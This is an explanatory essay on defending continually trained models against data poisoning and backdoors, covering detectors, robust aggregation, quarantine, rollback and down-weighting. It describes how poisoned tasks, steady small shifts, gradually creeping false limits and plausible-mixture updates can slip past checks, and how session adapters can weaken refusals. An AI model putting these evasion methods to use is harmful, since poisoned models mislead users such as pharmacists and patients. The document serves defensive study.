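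Korycki and Krawczyk's experiment depends on their stated assumption that a real change should become increasingly present as the stream continues, while attacks may come in bursts and usually make up a small share of the data. Even 100 clusters of 250 items are only 2.5% of the smallest stream. A detector can therefore treat size and persistence as signs that a change is honest. But if five pharmacists ask about a drug in its first week, their questions look more like the attack than like the real change. Korycki and Krawczyk didn't test whether their detector would notice such a small honest concept, and they didn't design either attack to evade that detector.

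### Poison that fills a whole task

When a model learns in stages, or tasks, a single supplier may provide all the data for one task, so poisoned inputs may make up more than a small share of the data. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker control of one task but no access to the model or to any other task. The attacker only blurred images and left their labels correct.

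In one experiment, a model learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. Blurring every training image of one class in the third task lowered the final accuracy on earlier tasks from 62% to 44%, and on later ones from 64% to 50%. When a model learned all ten classes together, the same blurring had no such effect on the classes from the other tasks. Checking accuracy on images held out from the poisoned task didn't reveal the attack, because the attacker had blurred those too.

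Pawlak and colleagues defend the model by saving its weights before each task and restoring them if the task looks poisoned. To check, they run the task's images through the network before and after training and measure how far the average activity in each layer has moved. They add up these distances layer by layer and flag the task if the running total rises more steeply than it did for an early task that the operator trusts. They measured the trusted task several times with different random starting points to get several possible thresholds.

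| Threshold for the steepness | Caught, all classes blurred | Caught, half the classes blurred | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value from the trusted task | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The percentages fit a test on 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones of each kind, although the paper gives the poisoned share as 8%. More importantly, all the clean tasks contained ordinary CIFAR-100 images, so the last column doesn't measure false alarms under honest change. For example, a hospital with an old scanner might honestly supply blurred images. If the detector flagged them, the model would lose the whole task, including anything it could have learned only from that hospital.

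### Learning from one task after another

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved limits for methods that learn each new task while penalising large departures from the previous weights. Their simplest case has one weight, w, whose true value w* never changes. After task t, the weight becomes

w_t = c_t · w_{t−1} + (1 − c_t) · y_t

where y_t is the value that the task's data supports, and c_t, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the method resists change. If an attacker adds the same amount Δ to every y_t, the average error m after T tasks satisfies

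m_T − Δ = (c₁ · c₂ · … · c_T) · (m₀ − Δ)

No choice of the c's both removes the initial error and keeps the weight from settling at the attacker's target, w* + Δ. If the product of the c's stays above zero, part of the initial error remains forever, even without an attack. If the product goes to zero, the weight settles at w* + Δ.

The attacker in this proof poisons every task. If only a share ν of the tasks carry the shift, and the resistance to change stays constant, the same calculation gives a smaller average error, νΔ, which still doesn't disappear with more data. The defender does better against other attacks.

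| Attack | What Hu and Duan proved |
|---|---|
| A fixed share of tasks, with a consistent shift | No method of this type can guarantee that the error vanishes. |
| A fixed share of tasks, with noise that has no consistent direction but grows with the number of tasks | No method of this type can guarantee that the error vanishes. |
| A fixed number of tasks, however many follow | With a suitable check, the error of a linear model tends to zero. |
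| A fixed share of tasks, with limited noise that has no consistent direction | The error of a linear model tends to zero, and in a special case a suitable penalty makes it fall faster. |

The check in the third row compares the model's last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of all earlier tasks. Apart from small terms, its score is the length of

E₁ · (w*_t − w*_{t−1}) + E₂ · η_{t−1} + E₃ · η_t

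where η is the poison in each task, w*_t is the best set of weights for task t, and the E's depend on the two tasks' data. If the score rises well above its recent average, the system discards both tasks, because it can't tell which of them contained the poison. When Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 image tasks, the check found every attack.

Honest change, the first term in the score, can raise the score just as poison does. The proof for the third row avoids this problem by assuming that the best weights are the same for every task. If a regulator changed a dose limit, the check might discard the last task before the change and the first one after it. The next two tasks would match, so the model could then learn the new limit. A false limit could get through in the same way if the attacker put it into every task from then on, because the check compares each task only with its neighbour. If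 the attacker instead raised the limit slightly with each task, the score might never jump.

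## Outside evidence and responses milder than rejection

If a false dose limit appears in every task from a certain date on, comparing one task with the next can't expose it, but checking the regulator's website could. An operator can often find information about an input outside the data stream, such as who sent it, who else reports the same thing, and whether it is true. The operator also has options besides training on an input at full strength or discarding it.

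### What a second piece of evidence adds

By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds that an input is poisoned:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs with poisoned inputs than with honest ones. If a filter flags 90% of poisoned inputs and 1% of honest ones, a flag has a ratio of 90. Suppose again that one input in 10,000 is poisoned, and that the operator also looks for signs of coordination, such as a group of accounts opened in the same hour from the same network. If these signs accompany half of the poisoned inputs and 1% of the honest ones, their ratio is 50.

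| Evidence | Odds of poison | Probability of poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| The filter flags the content | 90 to 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The filter flags the content, and there are signs of coordination | 4,500 to 9,999 | 31% |

If the operator rejects only inputs with both kinds of evidence, the filter discards 2.2 honest inputs for each poisoned one, instead of 111. More than two-thirds of the rejected inputs are still honest, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 45% because half of the poison shows no signs of coordination.

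Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two kinds of evidence are independent among both honest and poisoned inputs. This condition can easily fail when something new happens. When a new drug comes out, a pharmacy chain might open accounts for all its branches on the same morning, and their staff might ask about the drug. If 10% of the honest messages that the filter flags show signs of coordination, instead of 1%, the second ratio is only 5, and the probability of poison is 4.3%.

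Outside evidence can also show that an input is probably safe. If a sender has proved that they hold a pharmacist's licence, and honest senders do this ten times as often as attackers, the probability that their flagged message is poisoned falls from 0.9% to 0.09%. A content filter alone cannot supply this evidence, because an attacker can write whatever a licensed pharmacist would write.

### The sender's history

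A long record of harmless messages is evidence of good faith because it takes time to build. An attacker can still build one, or buy or steal an account that has one. New users and people who hide their identity for good reasons have no record.

Wikipedia has tested this kind of evidence on a large scale. Its volunteers can see whether an editor has registered and has a public profile, called a user page. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied how much these signals mattered on 23 language editions, where software flags edits whose ORES damage score exceeds a threshold. They compared edits that scored just below a threshold with those just above it. The two groups were similar, but only the second was flagged. The table shows how often volunteers reverted (undid) the edits.

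| Editor | Threshold | Reverted without a flag | Reverted with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | "Likely damaging" | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | "Likely damaging" | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered, no user page | "Maybe damaging" | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | "Maybe damaging" | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, volunteers reverted edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as edits by registered ones, although ORES had scored the edits similarly. With a flag, the gap nearly closed, mainly because volunteers started reverting registered editors they had previously left alone. But the flag widened the gap between editors with and without user pages. Operators therefore can't assume that adding a content score will make reviewers rely less on who the sender is.

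Some of the gap may be justified, since volunteers can notice differences between edits with the same score. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues also found that ORES overestimates the damage done by unregistered editors, so their edits were probably somewhat better than the scores suggested. ORES already uses registration status, so a volunteer who sees a high score and then becomes more suspicious because the editor is unregistered counts the same evidence twice. A reviewer of the pharmacists' assistant could easily make the same mistake with the age of an account if the anomaly score already included it.

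Wikipedia also blocks most editing through Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from. Some edits got through, and *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) found them similar in quality to edits by unregistered and first-time editors. Tor users were more likely to revert other people's work and seemed more prone to edit wars, so the block prevents some trouble. But they wrote more about politics, religion and technology and less about sport and music, so blocking them changes which topics the encyclopedia covers as well as how much it contains.

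### What rejection did to Wikipedia's newcomers

Between 2004 and 2007, a surge in new editors led Wikipedia's volunteers to adopt stricter rules and faster tools. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) measured what happened to well-meaning newcomers. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year without seeing the dates. They counted a newcomer as desirable if the edits were valuable or at least made in good faith.

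The share of desirable newcomers who had an edit from their first session reverted rose from 6.1% in the first half of 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The newcomers had hardly changed, since the proportion who were desirable stayed roughly constant from 2006 onwards.

The additional reverts can't directly explain most of that fall. They affected about 12% of desirable newcomers, and at the 2006 survival rate roughly a quarter of those would have stayed. Even if all of that quarter had left, that would account for only about 3 of the 14 percentage points. Deleted articles, warnings and complicated rules may account for some of the rest, and Halfaker and colleagues' statistical model also showed a decline over time that rejection did not explain.

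In that model, being reverted was associated with about 40% lower odds that a desirable newcomer would stay. The odds were lower still when the reverting editor had used an automated tool, although this estimate was very uncertain. When a newcomer protested on an article's discussion page in 2010, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time, compared with 7% for users of Huggle, an automated tool for approving or rejecting edits with one click.

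A pharmacist who can't tell that a message was rejected won't leave because of it, but can't object either. Wikipedia's reverts are public, so anyone who thinks one was a mistake can undo it. Users can't correct a training filter's mistakes unless the operator gives them a way to, for example by telling them that a message was left out of training and letting them supply a source.

Halfaker and colleagues suspect that the tools did harm partly because they offered only two responses, accept or reject. Earlier editors more often reworked clumsy contributions until they were useful.

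### Independent reports

A new dose limit is more likely to be real if several people who don't know each other report it. Suppose the odds that a regulator has changed a particular limit this week are 1 to 1,000, and that each independent report is ten times as likely if the change is real. One report raises the odds to 1 in 100, three make them even, and five make them 100 to 1. If all five reports come from one person with five accounts, they count as one report, and the odds are still 1 to 100.

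The operator therefore needs to count sources rather than messages. Requiring reports from pharmacists with different employers makes faking harder, but the operator then has to know who employs them. An attacker can also plant a rumour in a professional forum and have honest people repeat it. These are real pharmacists with good records, but their reports all have the same origin.

This test disadvantages true reports that only one source can make. A clinic that treats most of the country's patients with a rare disease may be the only place where a side effect shows up. A rule that requires three independent reports would permanently exclude the clinic's observation, while reports of a common drug's side effects would pass within days.

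### Trusted examples

An operator can also compare inputs with a small set of examples that someone has checked. Sun and colleagues built a filter for federated learning that needed only 20 such examples per class. The server computes the update that each class of checked examples would produce, then tries to rebuild each client's update by adding these together in non-negative amounts. If this leaves a large part of a client's update unaccounted for, the server treats that update as suspicious. It also checks whether the amounts add up to an implausibly large total.

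An attacker can pass both tests by sending an update that looks like a plausible mixture. One such attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR-10 photos to 65.6%, compared with 82.4% in clean training. The method's guarantees assume that examples of a class look much the same at every honest client, so they don't cover a clinic that describes familiar problems in an unusual dialect. A class missing from the trusted set may also have nothing to match it.

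A trusted set is only as reliable as the checking done on it. Zeng and colleagues tested the image detector described earlier, which failed after a single poisoned image got into its trusted set, and four other defences.

| What the defence does | Poison in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects models with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | Separation score (50 is guessing) | 99.9 | 62.8 |
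| Removes a backdoor, first method | 30 of 1,000 | How often the trigger still works | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| Removes a backdoor, second method | 8 of 1,000 | How often the trigger still works | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Trains a model despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Asking people to check the set doesn't always help. In the same study, human inspectors were much better than automated tools at spotting images with wrong labels, though they still missed many. When the attacker kept the labels correct and altered the images only slightly, the inspectors did about as well as random selection. A person checking pharmacists' messages would similarly struggle to spot a false dose limit written in ordinary words, unless they knew the correct limit or looked it up.

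### Checking the claim itself

Looking up the regulator's published limit tests whether the message is true, while the other kinds of evidence concern the sender. The lookup would stop both the pharmacist who sincerely remembers a foreign limit and the saboteur who copies the same sentence, and it would let through a true report from a brand-new account. Cretu and colleagues proposed a similar check for network traffic in 2007, in which a monitored server runs a suspicious packet to see whether it causes damage.

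An attacker can fake this evidence by changing the source. That is hard with a regulator's register but easy with a website that anyone can edit, as the Jar'Edo Wens hoax, which stayed on Wikipedia for ten years, suggests. Sources can also become circular. If the assistant has repeated a false limit to thousands of users and some of them publish it, a later search may find apparent confirmation that came from the assistant.

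Many useful messages can't be checked against outside evidence. Dialect and shorthand are neither true nor false, and a clinic's first observation of a side effect isn't in any register yet. Such a check would also miss an attacker who sends only accurate answers that favour one manufacturer.

### Limiting influence instead of excluding

Where the evidence leaves real doubt, an operator can let an input count for less. Centered clipping does this in federated learning. The server starts with a guess v at the average update, for example the previous round's result, and shortens any update that lies further than a radius τ from it:

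result = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here n is the number of clients and xᵢ is the update from client i. The five clients from the introduction sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. With v = 1 and τ = 2, the server treats the 50 as a 3, and the result is 1.4, compared with a mean of 10.8 and a median of 1.0. If the fifth client is an attacker, it can shift the result by at most τ/n, or 0.4. If it is an honest hospital with unusual patients, the model still moves a little in its direction, and can move further in later rounds.

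Clipping kept 98.8% accuracy when Karimireddy and colleagues tested it without attackers on clients whose data differed. When a fifth of the clients copied one honest client, it reached 91.5%, compared with 37.3% for Krum. Plain averaging did slightly better than clipping because copied honest updates are never extreme. Clipping is worth the small loss of accuracy when an attacker might send much larger updates.

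Its weakness is that the radius, τ, is hard to choose. If τ is too large, the rule becomes plain averaging, and if it is too small, honest clients with unusual data lose most of their influence. The right value depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server doesn't know. Karimireddy and colleagues used a simple formula that worked in their experiments, and they call choosing τ automatically an important open question. The available proof also covers at most 10% hostile clients, half the share in the copying experiment. Clipping also doesn't stop an attacker who makes small, steady pushes, because these stay inside any reasonable radius.

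### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues also made the harsher rules milder. The server shuffles the clients, divides them into small groups called buckets, averages the updates in each bucket, and applies the robust rule to those averages.

In the earlier example, 11 of the 21 clients sent −1 and 10 sent +1, so the median ignored almost half of them. If the clients are grouped into buckets of two, with one left over, many buckets contain one client of each kind and average 0. The median of the bucket averages is then 0, close to the true mean of −0.05, unless the two values match in every pair. In general, buckets of size s reduce the squared differences between honest inputs by a factor of s.

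The table shows how buckets of two changed accuracy on the handwritten digits when clients' data differed.

| Rule | No attackers: before | No attackers: with buckets | A fifth copy one client: before | A fifth copy one client: with buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
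| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Larger buckets protect unusual honest clients only when attackers are rare, because one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. If 10 of 100 clients are hostile and the buckets hold two, up to 10 of the 50 buckets contain an attacker, so the hostile share can double from 10% to 20%. With buckets of five it could reach 50%, where no robust rule can guarantee anything. The proof for Krum requires the contaminated share to stay below 25%, so with 10% hostile clients the buckets can hold at most two.

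### The cost of expecting too many attackers

Many robust rules need an estimate of how many clients are hostile. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, calculated what a wrong estimate costs. If there are n clients, f of them hostile, and the rule guards against g, with g at least f, then no such rule can guarantee a squared error smaller than

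g / (n − f − g)

times the average squared difference among honest clients. They also found a rule that comes within a constant factor of this limit. For 100 clients, the limit is as follows.

| Rule guards against | Nobody is hostile | Five clients are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

An operator who prepares for 40 attackers when there are five accepts a worst-case error about 13 times as large as necessary. The extra error grows as honest clients' data differ more, and is zero if their data are all the same.

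Guarding against too few attackers can be far worse than guarding against too many. Suppose the server drops the five highest and five lowest values before averaging, and six attackers each send a million. One of those values stays in and ruins the average. Chen and colleagues proved that the error in such cases can be arbitrarily large. This is a good reason to overestimate the number of attackers somewhat. Underestimating does less harm with clipping, because a few unexpected attackers can each move the result by only τ/n.

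### Separate models for separate users

The operator can also let a suspicious input change only the sender's own copy of the model. In federated learning, a method called Ditto gives each client a personal model alongside the shared one. Client i chooses its weights vᵢ to minimise

Fᵢ(vᵢ) + (μ/2) · ‖vᵢ − w‖²

where Fᵢ is the loss on its own data, w stands for the shared weights, and μ sets how strongly the personal model stays close to them. At μ = 0, each client learns alone. As μ grows without limit, everyone ends up with the shared model.

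In the earlier one-weight example, five clinics needed a value of 10 and everybody else needed 0. If the shared model stays at 0 and μ is 0.1, each of the five clinics gets a personal value of 9.1, close to the 10 it needs. The server no longer has to decide whether those five are honest, because an attacker's personal value affects only the attacker.

The system loses shared learning. If one clinic's adapter learns the name of a new drug, the other clinics' adapters don't. Each clinic also has to learn from its own few messages, which may not be enough. Any setting that passes information from personal models to the shared one can pass poison too.

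Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, report that Ditto also copes badly when bad data enters clients' training sets in every round. Their alternative replaces the average loss with a tilted one:

(1/t) · log(average of exp(t · loss))

A positive tilt t makes training concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, and a negative t makes it mostly ignore them. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one gets 25% of the weight in ordinary training, 95% with t = 1, and 0.6% with t = −1. A positive tilt helps people whom the model serves badly and a negative one protects against corrupted data, so a single tilt can't do both for the same example. *FedTilt* therefore uses one tilt between classes and another within each class. It can give extra weight to a class that the model handles badly while discounting the strangest examples in that class. This is a sensible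 compromise, but the first honest example of something new may well be among the strangest, and would then be discounted too.

For chat systems, Feng and colleagues studied the strictest form of separation, a session adapter whose updates cannot reach other users. The updates could still weaken the model's refusals during the same session, and a harmful answer can hurt people outside the conversation. Feng and colleagues recommend screening messages before the adapter learns from them.

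### Quarantine and retesting

An operator who can't judge a message today may be able to judge it in a month, once the regulator has published its notice or other clinics have reported the same side effect. Quarantine means storing the message without committing it until then.

Some Wikipedias use a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds edits back from readers until a reviewer approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), which examined 17 language editions, concludes that such systems may have substantial benefits with relatively little downside. Many users regarded the German edition's system as a success, but very few editions use FlaggedRevs. Some that do have struggled to find enough reviewers, partly because the interface is confusing.

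Quarantine delays grow when there are too few reviewers. Suppose the filter sends 100 messages a day to quarantine and the staff can review 60. After 50 days, 2,000 messages are waiting, and a new message will wait more than a month. New drugs and new laws make the queue grow fastest when the information is most urgent. If the value of a message halves every two weeks, a message delayed by four weeks loses three-quarters of its value. An attacker could also flood the queue with strange messages to delay the legitimate ones.

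Retesting quarantined messages can shorten the queue without more staff. After the live model has learned from accepted messages, the system scores the waiting ones again. If the model has learned the new drug's name from enough pharmacists whose milder wording was accepted, the remaining questions about that drug may now pass. Retesting is a form of automatic corroboration, so a false claim can also leave quarantine if enough copies of it have already passed.

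A more thorough test is to train a trial copy of the model on the quarantined messages and compare it with the current model. The comparison must include questions about recently verified facts, or correct updates will look like damage. Training a copy takes computing time, and a hidden backdoor would probably go undetected. But this test measures the combined effect of many messages, which scoring each message separately cannot do.

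### Rollback

An operator can also accept inputs quickly and undo any damage later. This requires saved copies of the weights from before the poison arrived. Restoring one removes the poison's effect completely, but it also removes everything the model has since learned from legitimate inputs. If the operator discovers an attack after eight weeks, the model loses eight weeks of updates about new drugs and changed limits. Restoring the weights also doesn't undo the wrong answers the model gave in the meantime.

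Removing only the poisoned messages' effect is difficult because each update depends on the weights left by earlier ones. Suppose a model's single weight starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each value it receives. A poisoned value of 10 moves it to 1, and ten clean values of 0 then bring it back to about 0.35. Subtracting the original change of 1 would leave the weight at about −0.65, further from the correct value of 0 than if the operator had done nothing.

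The reliable way to undo poisoning is to restore a copy of the model saved beforehand and repeat the training without the poisoned messages. This requires the operator to keep all the users' messages, which puts their privacy at risk, and to know which ones were poisoned. Keeping a separate adapter for each group of senders reduces the work, because the operator can delete or retrain one adapter and leave the others alone. Rollback works for mistakes that soon become obvious, such as a chatbot that starts insulting people, but it does little against a backdoor that nobody notices.

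### How much weight to give a doubtful input

All these options raise the question of how strongly the model should learn from an input that may be poisoned. Let w be the weight on its update, from 0 for rejection to 1 for full acceptance, and p the probability of poison. Suppose that an honest input brings a benefit of Bw and a poisoned one does harm of Hw². The expected gain is

(1 − p) · B · w − p · H · w²

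which is greatest at

w = (1 − p) · B / (2 · p · H)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table uses B = 1 and H = 100 and includes the probabilities from the Bayes example.

| Probability of poison | Best weight | Expected gain at that weight | Expected gain at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (no evidence) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9% (content flag) | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.495 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
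| 20% | 0.02 | 0.008 | −19 |
| 31% (flag and coordination) | 0.011 | 0.004 | −30 |

Rejection always has an expected gain of zero. At 1%, rejecting the input is slightly better than accepting it at full weight, but training on it at about half weight is better than either. By 20%, the best weight gains so little that rejection is almost as good, and simpler.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the weight. A very small weight then does negligible harm compared with its benefit, so some learning is always worthwhile unless poison is certain. The assumption is reasonable for a model near its best weights, where a small push in a bad direction raises the error roughly in proportion to the square of its length. If harm grew in direct proportion to the weight, the best choice would be to accept the input fully when p is below B/(B + H), which is 0.99%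 here, and otherwise to reject it. A backdoor may fit neither pattern, since in the experiment by Souly and colleagues 100 poisoned documents did nothing and 250 were enough.

The rule also treats each input separately, although an attacker can send many. If k messages are either all honest or all poisoned, and they push the model in the same direction, their combined harm grows with k². The best weight for each is then the formula's result divided by k. Ten linked messages with a 1% probability of poison should get a weight of about 0.05 each, which gives them the combined influence of one message. To apply this, an operator needs outside evidence of which messages are linked. Messages from ten pharmacists who independently ask about the same drug should not have their weights divided.

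Finally, B can vary between inputs. A routine question may be worth almost nothing to the model, while the first report of a changed limit may be worth 20 times as much as an average message. With B = 20, a report with a content flag gets full weight, and one that also shows signs of coordination gets a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.011. A high anomaly score can therefore be a reason to raise both p and B, and the two changes may cancel out. But the operator has to estimate B before knowing whether the report is true, and an attacker will try to make a false report look as valuable as a true one.

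Reduced weight is also less harmful than rejection to people whose messages always look unusual. At a weight of 0.1, the clinic with the rare dialect needs roughly ten times as many messages to teach the model its vocabulary. That is still unfair to the clinic, but its messages become a little less surprising each time the model learns from one.
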